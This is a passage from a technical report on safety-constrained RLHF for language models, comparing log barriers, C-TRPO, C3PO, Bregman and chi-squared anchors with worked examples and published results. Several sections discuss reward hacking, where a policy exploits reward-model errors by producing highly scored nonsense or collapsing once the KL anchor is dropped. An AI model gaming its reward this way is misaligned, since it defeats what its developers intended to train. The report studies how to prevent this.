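Helpfulness started at 2.39, so ZO-LBPG gained 0.35 and the primal-dual method gained 0.55. Part of that difference comes from primal-dual policies that broke the limit, but those with positive estimated margins still averaged 2.86, which is better than ZO-LBPG. A developer who cared only about the final policy could have picked one of these after checking it on fresh data.

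The zero in the table is also uncertain. The margin estimates have a standard error of about 0.05, so the policy with an estimated margin of 0.025 may have been slightly over the limit. Each perturbed policy produced only one response, and the experiment checked only the average margin of the 512 perturbed policies in each update, so some of them could have been unsafe even when the average was within the limit.

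The theorem doesn't cover this run either, because the program set its error allowances from the observed spread of the data. If we assume ℓ = L = 0.5 and use this experiment's settings, the theorem's formula requires nearly 10¹⁷ responses to estimate the margin for one update. The experiment used 1,024. The good result suggests that the theorem greatly overestimates the number of responses needed, but the evidence that the method is safe at this sample size is only empirical.

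The policy had only eight trainable parameters. Each one controlled the strength of a fixed change to the network's internal activity, along directions that Chen and colleagues had derived from responses labelled safe, unsafe, more helpful or less helpful. When they took the directions from the network's weights instead, changing the parameters had almost no effect on helpfulness or harmlessness. With so few parameters to train, the model had little opportunity to drift into incoherent text or exploit the reward model, so the experiment can't show what would happen if ordinary fine-tuning dropped the KL penalty.

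### The cost in human judgments

Each update in the language-model test used 1,024 responses with 256 safety judgments each, and 512 pairs with 256 judgments each for helpfulness and for harmlessness:

1,024 × 256 + 2 × 512 × 256 = 524,288.

One run of 300 updates requires 157,286,400 judgments. At ten seconds per judgment and 2,000 working hours a year, training eight parameters would take about 218 person-years of labour. BSO trained whole models on about 27,000 labelled pairs, but without any guarantee during training.

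Fewer evaluators might be enough. Training on the artificial problem stayed safe with eight per question, and the same reduction here would lower the total to 4.9 million. A larger policy would raise it again. The theoretical number of judgments grows as ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, where d is the number of parameters. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the first term doesn't depend on d, but leaving constants aside, that term is larger only when ε is below 1/d⁵, which is about 0.00003 for eight parameters. Increasing d from eight to eight million, a plausible size for a small adapter, would multiply the second term by 10³⁰. These are upper bounds, and actual requirements may be far lower, but they give no reason to expect the method to scale to ordinary fine-tuning with human evaluators.

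A developer could replace the evaluators with a learned cost model and compute gradients in the usual way, as LB-SGD does with observed costs. That would remove the d⁵ term and most of the labelling, but the estimated margin would be only as reliable as the cost model.

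## Mirror descent with the constraint built into the distance

Adding a log barrier to the objective changes the optimum, so even the best policy stops short of the limit. We can instead leave the objective unchanged and build the barrier into the measure of how far each update moves the policy. A step towards the limit then measures as long, so an ordinary cap on step length shortens it.

### Bregman divergences and the exponential update

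BSO used a Bregman divergence to compare two numbers, and the definition extends to whole policies. Let Φ be a strictly convex function of the policy's probabilities, which researchers call the mirror function. The Bregman divergence between π and π′ is

D_Φ(π‖π′) = Φ(π) − Φ(π′) − ∇Φ(π′)·(π − π′).

The tangent line has become a tangent plane at π′. The value usually changes if the two policies swap places. If Φ is the sum of the squared probabilities, D_Φ is the ordinary squared distance. If Φ is the negative entropy, Σ π log π, its derivative with respect to π(y) is log π(y) + 1, and

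D_Φ(π‖π′) = Σ π log π − Σ π′ log π′ − Σ (log π′ + 1)(π − π′) = Σ π log(π/π′),

because the probabilities of each policy add up to one. The result is KL(π‖π′).

Mirror descent, which Nemirovsky and Yudin introduced in 1983, makes an update rule out of any such divergence. It replaces the objective with a linear approximation at the current policy and charges for distance:

π_{k+1} maximises g·π − (1/α) D_Φ(π‖π_k),

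where g is the gradient of the objective and α is the step size. When the objective is expected reward, the linear approximation is exact and g(y) is just r(y). With negative entropy as Φ, the derivative of the whole expression must equal the same constant ν for every response, since the probabilities have to keep adding up to one:

r(y) − (1/α)[log(π(y)/π_k(y)) + 1] = ν.

Solving for π gives π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) exp(αr(y))/Z. This is the closed form for the KL-penalised objective, with the previous policy in place of the reference. The earlier run with a step limit but no anchor used this update, and the probability of the unsafe response rose to 99.6%.

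### The function behind TRPO's steps

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, caps the KL divergence instead of penalising it. Each update maximises the estimated gain in reward among policies within a KL divergence δ of the current one. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) presents TRPO and PPO as forms of mirror descent. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time an agent spends in each state taking each action. On the space of occupancy measures, TRPO's KL divergence, averaged over states, is the Bregman divergence generated by negative conditional entropy. In RLHF, if a whole response counts as one action, the states are prompts, and the occupancy measure for each prompt and response is the prompt's frequency times the probability of that response given the prompt.

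*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) places PPO, GRPO and GRPO's variant DAPO in a related framework, mirror learning, which combines a penalty for drifting from the old policy with a limit on which policies an update can produce. The framework guarantees convergence for a wide range of these penalties, so KL is one of many options.

KL divergence does not depend on the threshold for unsafe probability. Raising that probability from 0.095 to 0.105 gives a divergence of about 0.0006 nats whether the threshold is 0.10 or 0.50. A different mirror function can make the distance for the same change small when the threshold is far away and infinite when the change would cross it.

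### C-TRPO's safe trust region

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build such a function. Their method, constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), adds a barrier on the margin h to TRPO's mirror function:

Φ_C(π) = Φ_KL(π) + η φ(h(π)).

Here Φ_KL is the negative conditional entropy, η is the barrier weight and φ is a convex function whose slope goes to minus infinity as the margin shrinks to zero. Two candidates are −log x, the usual log barrier, and x log x. The Bregman divergence of a sum is the sum of the divergences, so the new distance between the current policy π_k and a proposed policy π is

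D_C(π_k‖π) = KL(π_k‖π) + η[φ(h_k) − φ(h) − φ′(h)(h_k − h)],

where h_k and h are their margins. With x log x, the bracket equals h_k log(h_k/h) − h_k + h, which goes to infinity as h goes to zero. Every policy at a finite distance therefore satisfies the constraint, and so does every policy in the trust region, however large δ is. A developer with several constraints adds one such bracket for each.

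An earlier method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), keeps the KL trust region but removes the part estimated to be outside the limit, so the constraint has no effect until the trust region reaches the limit. C-TRPO starts restricting updates before that point, and its update approaches CPO's as η goes to zero. *CSPO* (2026), a later paper on safe reinforcement learning, describes C-TRPO's updates near the limit as conservative but stable.

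### The surrogate divergence

The program can't compute D_C exactly because the formula includes the expected cost of a policy that has not yet produced any samples. Milosevic and colleagues estimate the change in cost, ΔC, from the current policy's samples, weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Subtracting ΔC from h_k gives an estimate of the new margin that is accurate to first order in the step size. For a longer step, the worst-case error in cost includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later costs. This factor is 99 at γ = 0.99 and zero for a task with a single action.

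The surrogate also swaps the two policies, so that the new one comes first. For very small steps the swap has no effect, since both versions have the same curvature at the current policy. It does matter near the limit. With x log x, the surrogate's barrier term is

h log(h/h_k) − h + h_k,

which equals h_k at h = 0. The table gives the barrier term for a policy with a margin of 0.05 and η = 1.

| Share of the margin used | Ideal divergence, x log x | Surrogate, x log x | Surrogate, −log x |
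|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.070 | 0.033 | 1.40 |
| 99% | 0.181 | 0.047 | 3.62 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.050 | infinite |

Milosevic and colleagues used x log x in their experiments because it performed better, so the distance in their program stays finite at the constraint limit. A trust region can then include policies with no margin left. Including them becomes easier as the margin shrinks, because using all of it adds only ηh_k to the distance. In proving that C-TRPO approaches CPO as η goes to zero, they state that the surrogate goes to infinity at the constraint limit. This is true for −log x but not for x log x, although the proposition holds for both.

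The surrogate still offers some protection. The program sets it to infinity beyond the limit and rejects the step. The surrogate's slope is also infinite at the limit, so an exact solver would normally stop just inside. But it could stop arbitrarily close, where a small error in the estimated cost is enough to put the real policy over the limit.

When the current policy breaks the limit, the program ignores reward and reduces cost under an ordinary KL trust region. Recovery continues until the cost falls to 80% of the limit, because a policy that went back to maximizing reward as soon as it was feasible could get stuck at the limit. Milosevic and colleagues tested this rule separately and found that it made both C-TRPO and CPO safer, but C-TRPO without it still accumulated less excess cost than CPO with it.

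### Why the optimum stays the same

A barrier in the objective and a barrier in the distance lead to different policies because the distance from a policy to itself is zero, and so is its gradient there. Once the policy stops changing, the distance no longer affects it. With the barrier in the distance, the policy therefore stops only when it can't improve the objective further. A barrier in the objective has a nonzero gradient everywhere, which is why the running example without a KL anchor stopped at an unsafe probability of 0.09 with η = 0.01.

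The mathematics is simplest for exact mirror descent with a fixed reward and φ = −log x. Each update changes the gradient of the mirror function, log π(y) + (η/h)c(y), by αr(y) plus a constant. These changes add up, so after k updates

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(αk r(y) − (η/h_k − η/h_0) c(y)).

The reward term grows with every update while the barrier weight stays fixed, so the barrier's weight relative to the reward is η/(αk). This ratio shrinks as training goes on, so the policy follows the central path without a hand-chosen schedule for η. The policy stays safe because, if h_k reached zero, the exponent in the formula would remove every response with a positive cost and restore the policy's full margin.

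The next table shows the earlier run with a step limit and no anchor, then the same run with only the distance changed, with α = 0.5 and η = 0.01.

| Updates | Unsafe probability, KL distance | Unsafe probability, barrier in the distance | Refusals, barrier in the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.076 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.088 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.095 | 0.07 |
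| 8 | 0.82 | 0.097 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.996 | 0.099 | 0.0002 |

The policy passes 0.09 at the third update and keeps approaching 0.10. Refusals disappear because nothing in this run keeps the policy close to the reference. The new distance replaces only the KL term between successive policies, so a developer who also wants to penalize distance from the reference has to leave that KL penalty in the objective. The updates would then approach the constrained optimum from the section on multipliers, where the policy refuses 7% of the time.

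Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case where the objective contains a convex term such as a log barrier and the distance is derived from the same function. With exact calculations, their method converges at a geometric rate for any step size. With inexact calculations, it converges at the same rate until it reaches an error floor. However, it converges to the optimum of the objective with the barrier included, which can differ from the optimum of the original problem. Reducing the barrier weight reduces this bias but also slows the guaranteed rate. In a task with a single action, a step size of 0.5 and a weight of 0.01, their bound on the error halves only every 139 updates. They suggest shrinking the weight during training if the aim is to solve the original problem.

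Their added term also applies to each state separately. In RLHF that would mean a barrier on the expected cost for each prompt, which is stricter than a limit on the average over prompts. C-TRPO's mirror function can use the average directly.

### What the theorems require

Milosevic and colleagues prove that in the continuous version of C-TRPO, where updates are infinitely small, a policy that starts inside the feasible set never leaves it, and its expected reward converges to the highest value any feasible policy can reach. They also prove that when several feasible policies are optimal, training converges to the one closest to the starting policy under D_C. No other optimal policy has fewer constraints exactly at their limits.

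Both results assume finitely many states and actions and exact values for every cost and gradient. They also need a policy class that can represent every policy, with parameters that can change the policy in any direction from any point. A table with one adjustable number for each state and action meets this requirement, but a language model doesn't because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. The paper prints the condition on φ as a slope that goes to plus infinity at zero margin, but this must be a sign error. The slope of a convex function can only rise as the margin grows, and both of the paper's choices of φ have slopes that go to minus infinity at zero margin.

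C-TRPO's guarantees are weaker for updates of finite size. They bound how much reward one update can lose and how far its cost can exceed the estimate, but they don't rule out a constraint violation. Milosevic and colleagues didn't analyse the effect of estimating the divergence from a limited number of samples.

### C3PO

Like TRPO, C-TRPO takes a lot of computation because it must approximately solve a large system of equations at every step. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) replace C-TRPO with C3PO, which adds one term to the PPO loss.

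They use the −log x barrier this time and limit it separately from KL. Its divergence depends only on the ratio of the new margin to the old one:

D_B = h/h_k − 1 − log(h/h_k).

A cap on D_B is therefore a cap on the share of the remaining margin that one update may use. If w is that share, the update has to keep the estimated increase in cost, ΔC, at or below wh_k. C3PO enforces this with the kind of fixed price on violations described earlier, so the added loss is

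κ max(0, ΔC − min(h_k, wh_k)).

In the experiments, κ was 30 and w was 0.05, which corresponds to a cap of about 0.0013 on D_B. Each update could then use up to 5% of the remaining margin without incurring the penalty. At this rate, 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% of the original margin is left after 14 updates, and about 10% after 45. In the running example, 14 updates could raise the unsafe probability from 0.05 to at most 0.076. The mirror descent run above reached 0.076 in one update.

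The allowance shrinks with the margin but never becomes zero, so the policy can keep moving towards the limit. Once the policy is over the limit, h_k is negative and the minimum is h_k. The penalty then applies until the estimated cost is back at the threshold, and the program needs no separate recovery step. Setting w = 1 gives an older method, P3O, which penalizes the policy only for going over the limit.

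C3PO achieves this simplicity by replacing the infinite barrier with a finite penalty. Past the allowance, the penalty rises at a constant rate, so an update may still cross the limit if the gain in reward is large enough. The exactness theorem rules this out only when κ exceeds the correct multiplier for that update and the problem is concave, which it is not in a network's parameters. The penalty also applies only to increases in cost, whereas C-TRPO's distance penalizes large changes in either direction.

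### Results on simulated robots

Milosevic and colleagues tested both methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Four tasks reward a robot for travelling far and count high speed as a cost. The other four reward it for actions such as reaching goals or pressing buttons, and count unsafe states as a cost. Each run lasted 10 million steps with a cost threshold of 25, and they used five random seeds. The table comes from the C3PO experiments and gives average reward followed by final cost.

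| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,019 / 13.2 | 3,106 / 25.1 | 3,122 / 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 / 13.3 | 2,841 / 12.1 | 2,824 / 23.1 | 3,020 / 27.0 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,746 / 12.2 | 5,569 / 16.2 | 5,492 / 4.2 |
| Hopper | 1,674 / 9.9 | 1,621 / 17.7 | 1,696 / 25.7 | 1,633 / 14.6 |
| CarButton | 2.3 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 1.1 / 33.5 | 0.2 / 40.9 |
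| PointGoal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 20.4 / 28.2 | 5.7 / 17.1 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 29.8 / 23.1 | 0.9 / 13.1 |
| PointPush | 4.5 / 20.2 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 28.9 | 0.7 / 14.1 |

C3PO ended over the cost limit on CarButton and PointGoal, with more than twice the permitted cost on CarButton, so its high rewards on those tasks are not evidence of a better feasible policy. Its clearest success is PointPush, where it had the highest reward of the four methods and a cost below 25. CarButton was hard for every method. Only CPPO-PID, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller, finished under the limit there, and its average reward was −1.2.

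On Humanoid and RacecarCircle, by contrast, C3PO finished with costs of 1.2 and 5.0, far below the limit, and got less reward than C-TRPO, even though a receding barrier has no bias in theory.

In the original C-TRPO experiments, which used the same eight tasks, C-TRPO's final costs were 36.8 on CarButton, 29.6 on PointGoal and 27.1 on PointPush. The paper still classes the method as "probably safe" because it averages normalised costs across tasks, so costs below the limit on some tasks offset violations on others.

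C-TRPO improved on CPO mainly by breaking the limit less often and by smaller amounts during training. Its total excess cost was much lower than CPO's on Ant (244 versus 1,324), HalfCheetah (105 versus 1,142) and Hopper (1,056 versus 3,568), but the two methods' totals were within 4% of each other on CarButton, PointGoal and PointPush. P3O had a lower total than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks, but its reward was much lower on three of the navigation tasks.

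Milosevic and colleagues attribute C-TRPO's remaining violations largely to errors in the estimated distance. When they added random noise to the cost estimates on Ant, the excess cost during training grew with the noise, while the final reward fell only slightly. Raising the barrier weight to 1 did not reduce reward on most tasks, but raising it further did.

A policy can also meet an average limit and still fail in many individual episodes. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims for hard constraints rather than average ones, tested C-TRPO on a similar set of tasks. The policies trained with C-TRPO completed 52% to 98% of episodes safely, depending on the task.

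### Language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of C-TRPO or C3PO on a language model. Milosevic and colleagues name language-model fine-tuning as future work for C3PO. The closest work in RLHF is ZO-LBPG, which puts the barrier in the objective.

Researchers have changed the trust region in language-model training for other reasons. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that PPO's clipping limits rare tokens too much and common tokens too little. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the ratio is 2 and clipping applies, although the policy has hardly changed. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The paper replaces the ratio with an estimate of the divergence between the old and new policies, and reports faster and more stable training than GRPO.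 *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a projection that brings each token's distribution back within a KL limit when an update exceeds it.

These methods show that a more carefully chosen distance is practical to compute at the scale of language models, but neither includes a cost. Both also work token by token, whereas a cost model scores the finished response and the margin is an average over many prompts. A safe trust region would need a separate estimate of how each update changes that average.

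ΔC would in one respect be easier to estimate than in robotics. If a whole response counts as one action, expected cost is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the first-order estimate is exact apart from sampling noise. But that noise could be severe. An update that makes every token of a 200-token response 1% more likely multiplies the response's probability by 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3, so a few responses can dominate the estimate.

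C3PO's small allowance adds to the difficulty. For a policy with an unsafe rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, w = 0.05 allows the rate to rise by 0.25 percentage points per update. An estimate of the current rate from 1,024 responses has a standard error of about 0.7 points, nearly three times that allowance.

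## Designing a barrier-shaped anchor

C-TRPO measures its barrier-shaped distance from the previous policy, so it limits each step but lets the policy drift over many steps. A developer could instead measure the same distance from the fixed reference policy and use it in place of the KL anchor. The derivation and worked numbers for this anchor are original to this report.

### A price set by the margin

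Let h_ref be the reference's margin, and add a log barrier to the negative entropy that generates KL. The Bregman divergence from the reference, with weights β and η on its two parts, is

D(π‖π_ref) = β KL(π‖π_ref) + η [h/h_ref − 1 − log(h/h_ref)].

The bracket is zero when the policy has the same margin as the reference, and it goes to infinity as the margin h goes to zero. Training maximises E[r] − D. At the best policy, the derivative with respect to each response's probability must equal the same constant ν:

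r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] − η(1/h − 1/h_ref) c(y) = ν.

Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β), with λ = η(1/h − 1/h_ref).

This is the KL-anchored policy with a multiplier on cost, as in the section on multipliers. Adding a plain log barrier, η log h, to the usual KL-penalised objective gives the same formula with λ = η/h. In both versions the developer chooses η and the margin determines the multiplier, which grows without limit as the policy nears the threshold.

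The formula is not fully explicit, because the margin h depends on the policy. But a higher λ lowers the expected cost and so widens the margin, while a wider margin requires a lower λ. Only one value of λ is therefore consistent, and a simple search finds it. The margin is an average over prompts, so the same λ applies to all of them.

In the running example, with β = 0.5 and η = 0.05, the safe response and the refusal have a combined weight of 4.78, and the unsafe response has a weight of 2.73 × e^(−2λ). With the plain barrier, λ settles at 1.13. The unsafe response then has a weight of 0.283 and a probability of 0.283/5.07 ≈ 0.056. That leaves a margin of 0.044, and dividing η by this margin (0.05/0.044) gives back λ = 1.13. With the Bregman version, λ settles at 0.98, and the unsafe response has a weight of 0.386 and a probability of 0.386/5.17 ≈ 0.075. Both policies refuse 7% of the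 time.

If the unsafe response scored 3 instead of 2, its probability would rise to only 0.075 with the plain barrier and 0.083 with the Bregman version, but to 0.45 with the fixed penalty of 0.82.

Both versions can also be solved for the reward, as DPO requires. This gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + λc plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. The resulting loss is the same as in SafeDPO and BSO, except that λ replaces their fixed safety margin. However, λ depends on the current policy's margin, so training needs fresh responses and a cost model to score them, which DPO was designed to avoid.

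### When the price is negative

The Bregman version has a flaw, which is easiest to see after multiplying out the bracket. Apart from a constant, the objective is

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + η log h + (η/h_ref) E[c].

The last term rewards unsafe answers. In the running example, it adds 0.05/0.05 = 1 per unsafe answer, as if the unsafe response had a reward of 3 under the plain barrier. This bonus grows as the reference's safety margin shrinks.

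The bonus comes from the definition of a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the tangent at the starting point. A distance from the reference must be smallest at the reference, so it increases whether the policy becomes safer or more harmful. If h is greater than h_ref, λ is negative, and the anchor pulls the policy back towards the reference's rate of harm.

Suppose people dislike the unsafe response and the reward model gives it 0 instead of 2. Ordinary KL-penalised training then lowers its probability from 0.05 to 0.010. The Bregman anchor, which is meant to prevent harm, lowers it only to 0.021, leaving the unsafe response about twice as likely as under KL training. The table compares both cases, along with two possible repairs.

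| Anchor | Unsafe probability, unsafe reward 2 | Price λ | Unsafe probability, unsafe reward 0 | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL only | 0.363 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| KL and plain barrier | 0.056 | 1.13 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| KL and Bregman barrier, from the reference | 0.075 | 0.98 | 0.021 | −0.37 |
| Same, but only when less safe than the reference | 0.075 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0 |
| KL and Bregman barrier, from zero harm | 0.067 | 1.03 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

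The fourth row sets the bracket to zero whenever h is at least h_ref. The bracket's slope is already zero at h_ref, so the change creates no jump or corner, and the objective stays concave in the probabilities. The policy can become safer than the reference without any penalty except through KL.

The last row measures the barrier relative to a policy that never causes harm. If costs are never negative, such a policy has the largest possible margin, b, so λ = η(1/h − 1/b) can't fall below zero. But learned cost models often give safe answers negative scores, which can push the margin above b and make λ negative. The developer would then have to set those scores to zero or use the rule in the fourth row.

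The plain barrier is the simplest choice and never rewards harm, but it penalizes harm even when the policy is very safe, with a weight of at least 0.5 in this example. The rectified penalty of Pandit and colleagues is also one-sided, but it has no effect until the policy breaks the limit.

All of these terms depend on average cost. Pandit and colleagues considered limiting the cost of each response but rejected this because training would then focus on the worst violation it could find, which they expect to be brittle.

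### Dropping KL and keeping the barrier

Both derivations add a barrier to the anchor but keep the KL term. To see what the KL term contributes, we can add a fourth response to the running example, harmless nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores at 3. The reference produces it one time in a million.

With KL and the plain barrier, the nonsense has a weight of 10⁻⁶ × e⁶ ≈ 0.0004 and a probability of about 0.00008. Without KL, the best policy produces the nonsense every time. The expected reward is then 3 and the margin is 0.10, both the highest available. A stricter threshold or a larger η would change nothing, because the policy is far from the limit.

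The Bregman barrier does no better on its own. It depends only on the margin, so the distance between any two policies with the same harm rate is zero. Moving from the reference to constant nonsense doubles the margin, and the barrier penalty for that move is only 0.05 × (2 − 1 − log 2) ≈ 0.015 units of reward. The KL penalty for the same move is 0.5 × 13.8 = 6.9.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a policy trained without the KL penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit reward-model errors. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* reports an example in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with PPO and no constraint. Reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the KL divergence from the original model spiked. That run had no safety barrier, but a barrier on harm would not keep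 a policy from producing harmless gibberish.

Chen and colleagues ran ZO-LBPG on a language model with a barrier and no KL term, but the policy had only eight trainable parameters. The small adapter acted as an anchor by limiting how far the policy could drift, so this run is not evidence that an anchor is unnecessary.

### What researchers have trained so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model trained with a Bregman barrier measured from the reference model. Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO only on simulated robots. In their method, the pull towards the starting harm rate matters less, because the starting point moves with every update.

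The plain version is closer to what researchers have tested. MOPO combines a KL anchor with Lagrange multipliers, but Agnihotri and colleagues also tried a variant with a relaxed log barrier and found it less effective. The variant's optimal policy has the form derived above, with preference rates in place of reward and cost.

Any barrier-shaped anchor would have to rely on an estimate of the margin. To allow for sampling error, MOPO can replace each estimated preference rate with a pessimistic one, the lowest average obtainable by reweighting the data within a small KL divergence of the reference. In a barrier, a pessimistic margin would strengthen the penalty, so this error would be less likely to make the anchor too weak.

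### Other ways to measure distance

Most proposals to redesign the anchor change how it measures distance and include no score for harm. A large family uses f-divergences,

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[f(π/π_ref)],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL(π‖π_ref) corresponds to f(u) = u log u, and the reversed divergence KL(π_ref‖π) to −log u. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Reverse KL* that DPO works with many of them. (The "reverse KL" in their title is the ordinary RLHF penalty.) If the slope f′ is invertible and has no finite value at zero, the reward is

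r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant,

and the constant cancels within a preference pair. Their experiments show that the choice of divergence shifts the balance between reward and variety in the model's responses.

Some of this literature calls such an f a "barrier", but only in the sense that, like KL, it keeps the probability of every response the reference might generate above zero, including harmful ones. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) explains how this property helps when a developer trains a separate policy for each objective and combines them when generating text. If f isn't a barrier in this sense, no method of combining the policies can guarantee a result within any fixed distance of the best one.

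The running example shows how much changing the divergence can achieve. For each divergence below, β is just large enough to bring the unsafe probability down to 0.10. Chi-squared here means f(u) = (u − 1)²/2.

| Anchor | β | Refusals | Unsafe probability if its reward rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 1.75 | 22% | 0.16 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 2.31 | 26% | 0.22 |
| Chi-squared | 1.30 | 16% | 0.14 |

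All three restrain the refusal rate as well as the harm rate, and exceed the limit when the reward changes. KL with the plain barrier kept refusals at 7% and stayed within the limit in both cases.

In *Beyond KL Divergence*, Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026) replaced the KL anchor with other Bregman divergences in a variant of GRPO. When the divergence was half the squared difference between token probabilities, Qwen3-1.7B scored 86.7% on GSM8K, compared with 81.2% for the baseline. On a programming benchmark, a divergence defined by a small neural network gave a score of 60.8% and responses 36% shorter than the baseline's.

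These gains on one small model don't carry over to safety. Suppose a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, with the other tokens scaled down in proportion. The squared distance is at most 0.0001, while the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. Squared distance therefore barely penalises behaviour that the reference model almost never shows.

### Chi-squared and reward error

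The chi-squared divergence goes the other way and penalises rare behaviour far more than KL does. A policy that always gives a one-in-a-million answer has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 500,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why this scale suits RLHF. Let e(y) be the reward model's error and ε² its average square on responses from the reference, where the preference data came from. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

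E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)|e|] ≤ ε √(1 + 2D_χ²(π‖π_ref)).

So the chi-squared divergence limits how much the reward model's accuracy can deteriorate as the policy moves. KL gives no such bound, as the heavy-tailed construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart* illustrates. Across three increasingly rare exploits in that construction, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 5,000 to 50 million. The chi-squared bound requires ε to be finite, so it does not cover an error with infinite variance under the reference.

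Chi-squared alone can push a probability to exactly zero, as it does for refusals in the running example with β = 0.5. The reward can't be recovered from a zero probability, so Huang and colleagues add KL back to allow a DPO-style loss. Their method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref, and clips extreme values. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ideal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by a factor of order 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal 21 and about 485 million.

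The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. Let C be the average of π*/π_ref over responses from π*, which is small when the preference data covers π* well. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times √(C/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. DPO's guarantee depends instead on how well the data covers the worst-covered policy the network can represent.

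Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a good response and a bad one, both so rare that the preference data may contain neither. The reward model may confuse the two. DPO gives the bad response a high probability when β is small, and stays too close to the reference to improve when β is large. χPO limits the bad response to a probability of about 1/(βn), which allows a β small enough for the policy to improve.

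The theorem assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy, that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards are bounded. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know, and choosing β without it weakens the bound to C/√n. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind for preferences that don't follow any reward function.

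They tested χPO on TL;DR summaries with Pythia-1B, using GPT-4o as judge. The figures are win rates against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of the two methods are within the margin of error of each other. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a β that is too small. It also stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, so part of that advantage comes from a stronger penalty.

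Chi-squared and a safety barrier protect against different failures, and a developer could use both. Whatever the divergence, the barrier changes the solution only by replacing r with r − λc. A χPO-style anchor with a plain barrier would therefore limit how much the policy amplifies rare responses and how often it causes harm, including harm already common in the reference. Nobody seems to have tried the combination.

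### Anchors that encode behaviour

Another approach uses a familiar distance measure but applies it only to behaviour that matters for safety. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) penalises changes in the network's raw scores for a predefined list of safety tokens during supervised fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest discrepancy scores. It also gives the more important tokens extra weight in the reference's distribution but not in the trained model's, so the target favours important safety tokens more than the reference does.

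This shifted target reduces the problem that gave the Bregman barrier a negative penalty. But both methods protect only certain tokens, so a model could keep its usual probabilities for those tokens and still give harmful answers that don't depend on them. Neither method lets the developer set a maximum harm rate.

Preference data can also serve as an anchor. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses f-divergences to separate responses with above-average reward from those below average. f-GRPO's divergence doesn't measure distance from the reference, and with the link functions the paper recommends, the ideal policy eventually reaches the maximum reward. A hybrid version adds a loss on human preference pairs, and Haldar and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking in safety training with a learned reward model. The pairs encode which behaviour people want, but only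 for the kinds of responses they contain.

The online refiner replaces the fixed reference with a target that changes with each response. The original model receives the prompt and the policy's response and returns a minimally corrected version, copying whatever is already good. The policy then trains towards the corrected text. In the PPO experiments, reward kept rising with this method but levelled off with a fixed KL penalty. On four programming benchmarks, adding the refiner to DAPO raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 30.8% in relative terms.

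A developer could turn the refiner into an anchor on behaviour by asking it to remove harmful content. However, training uses a correction only if it has a higher reward than the original response. In the running example, changing the unsafe answer into the safe one lowers the reward from 2 to 1, so this filter would discard the correction needed for safety. The filter would have to take cost into account.

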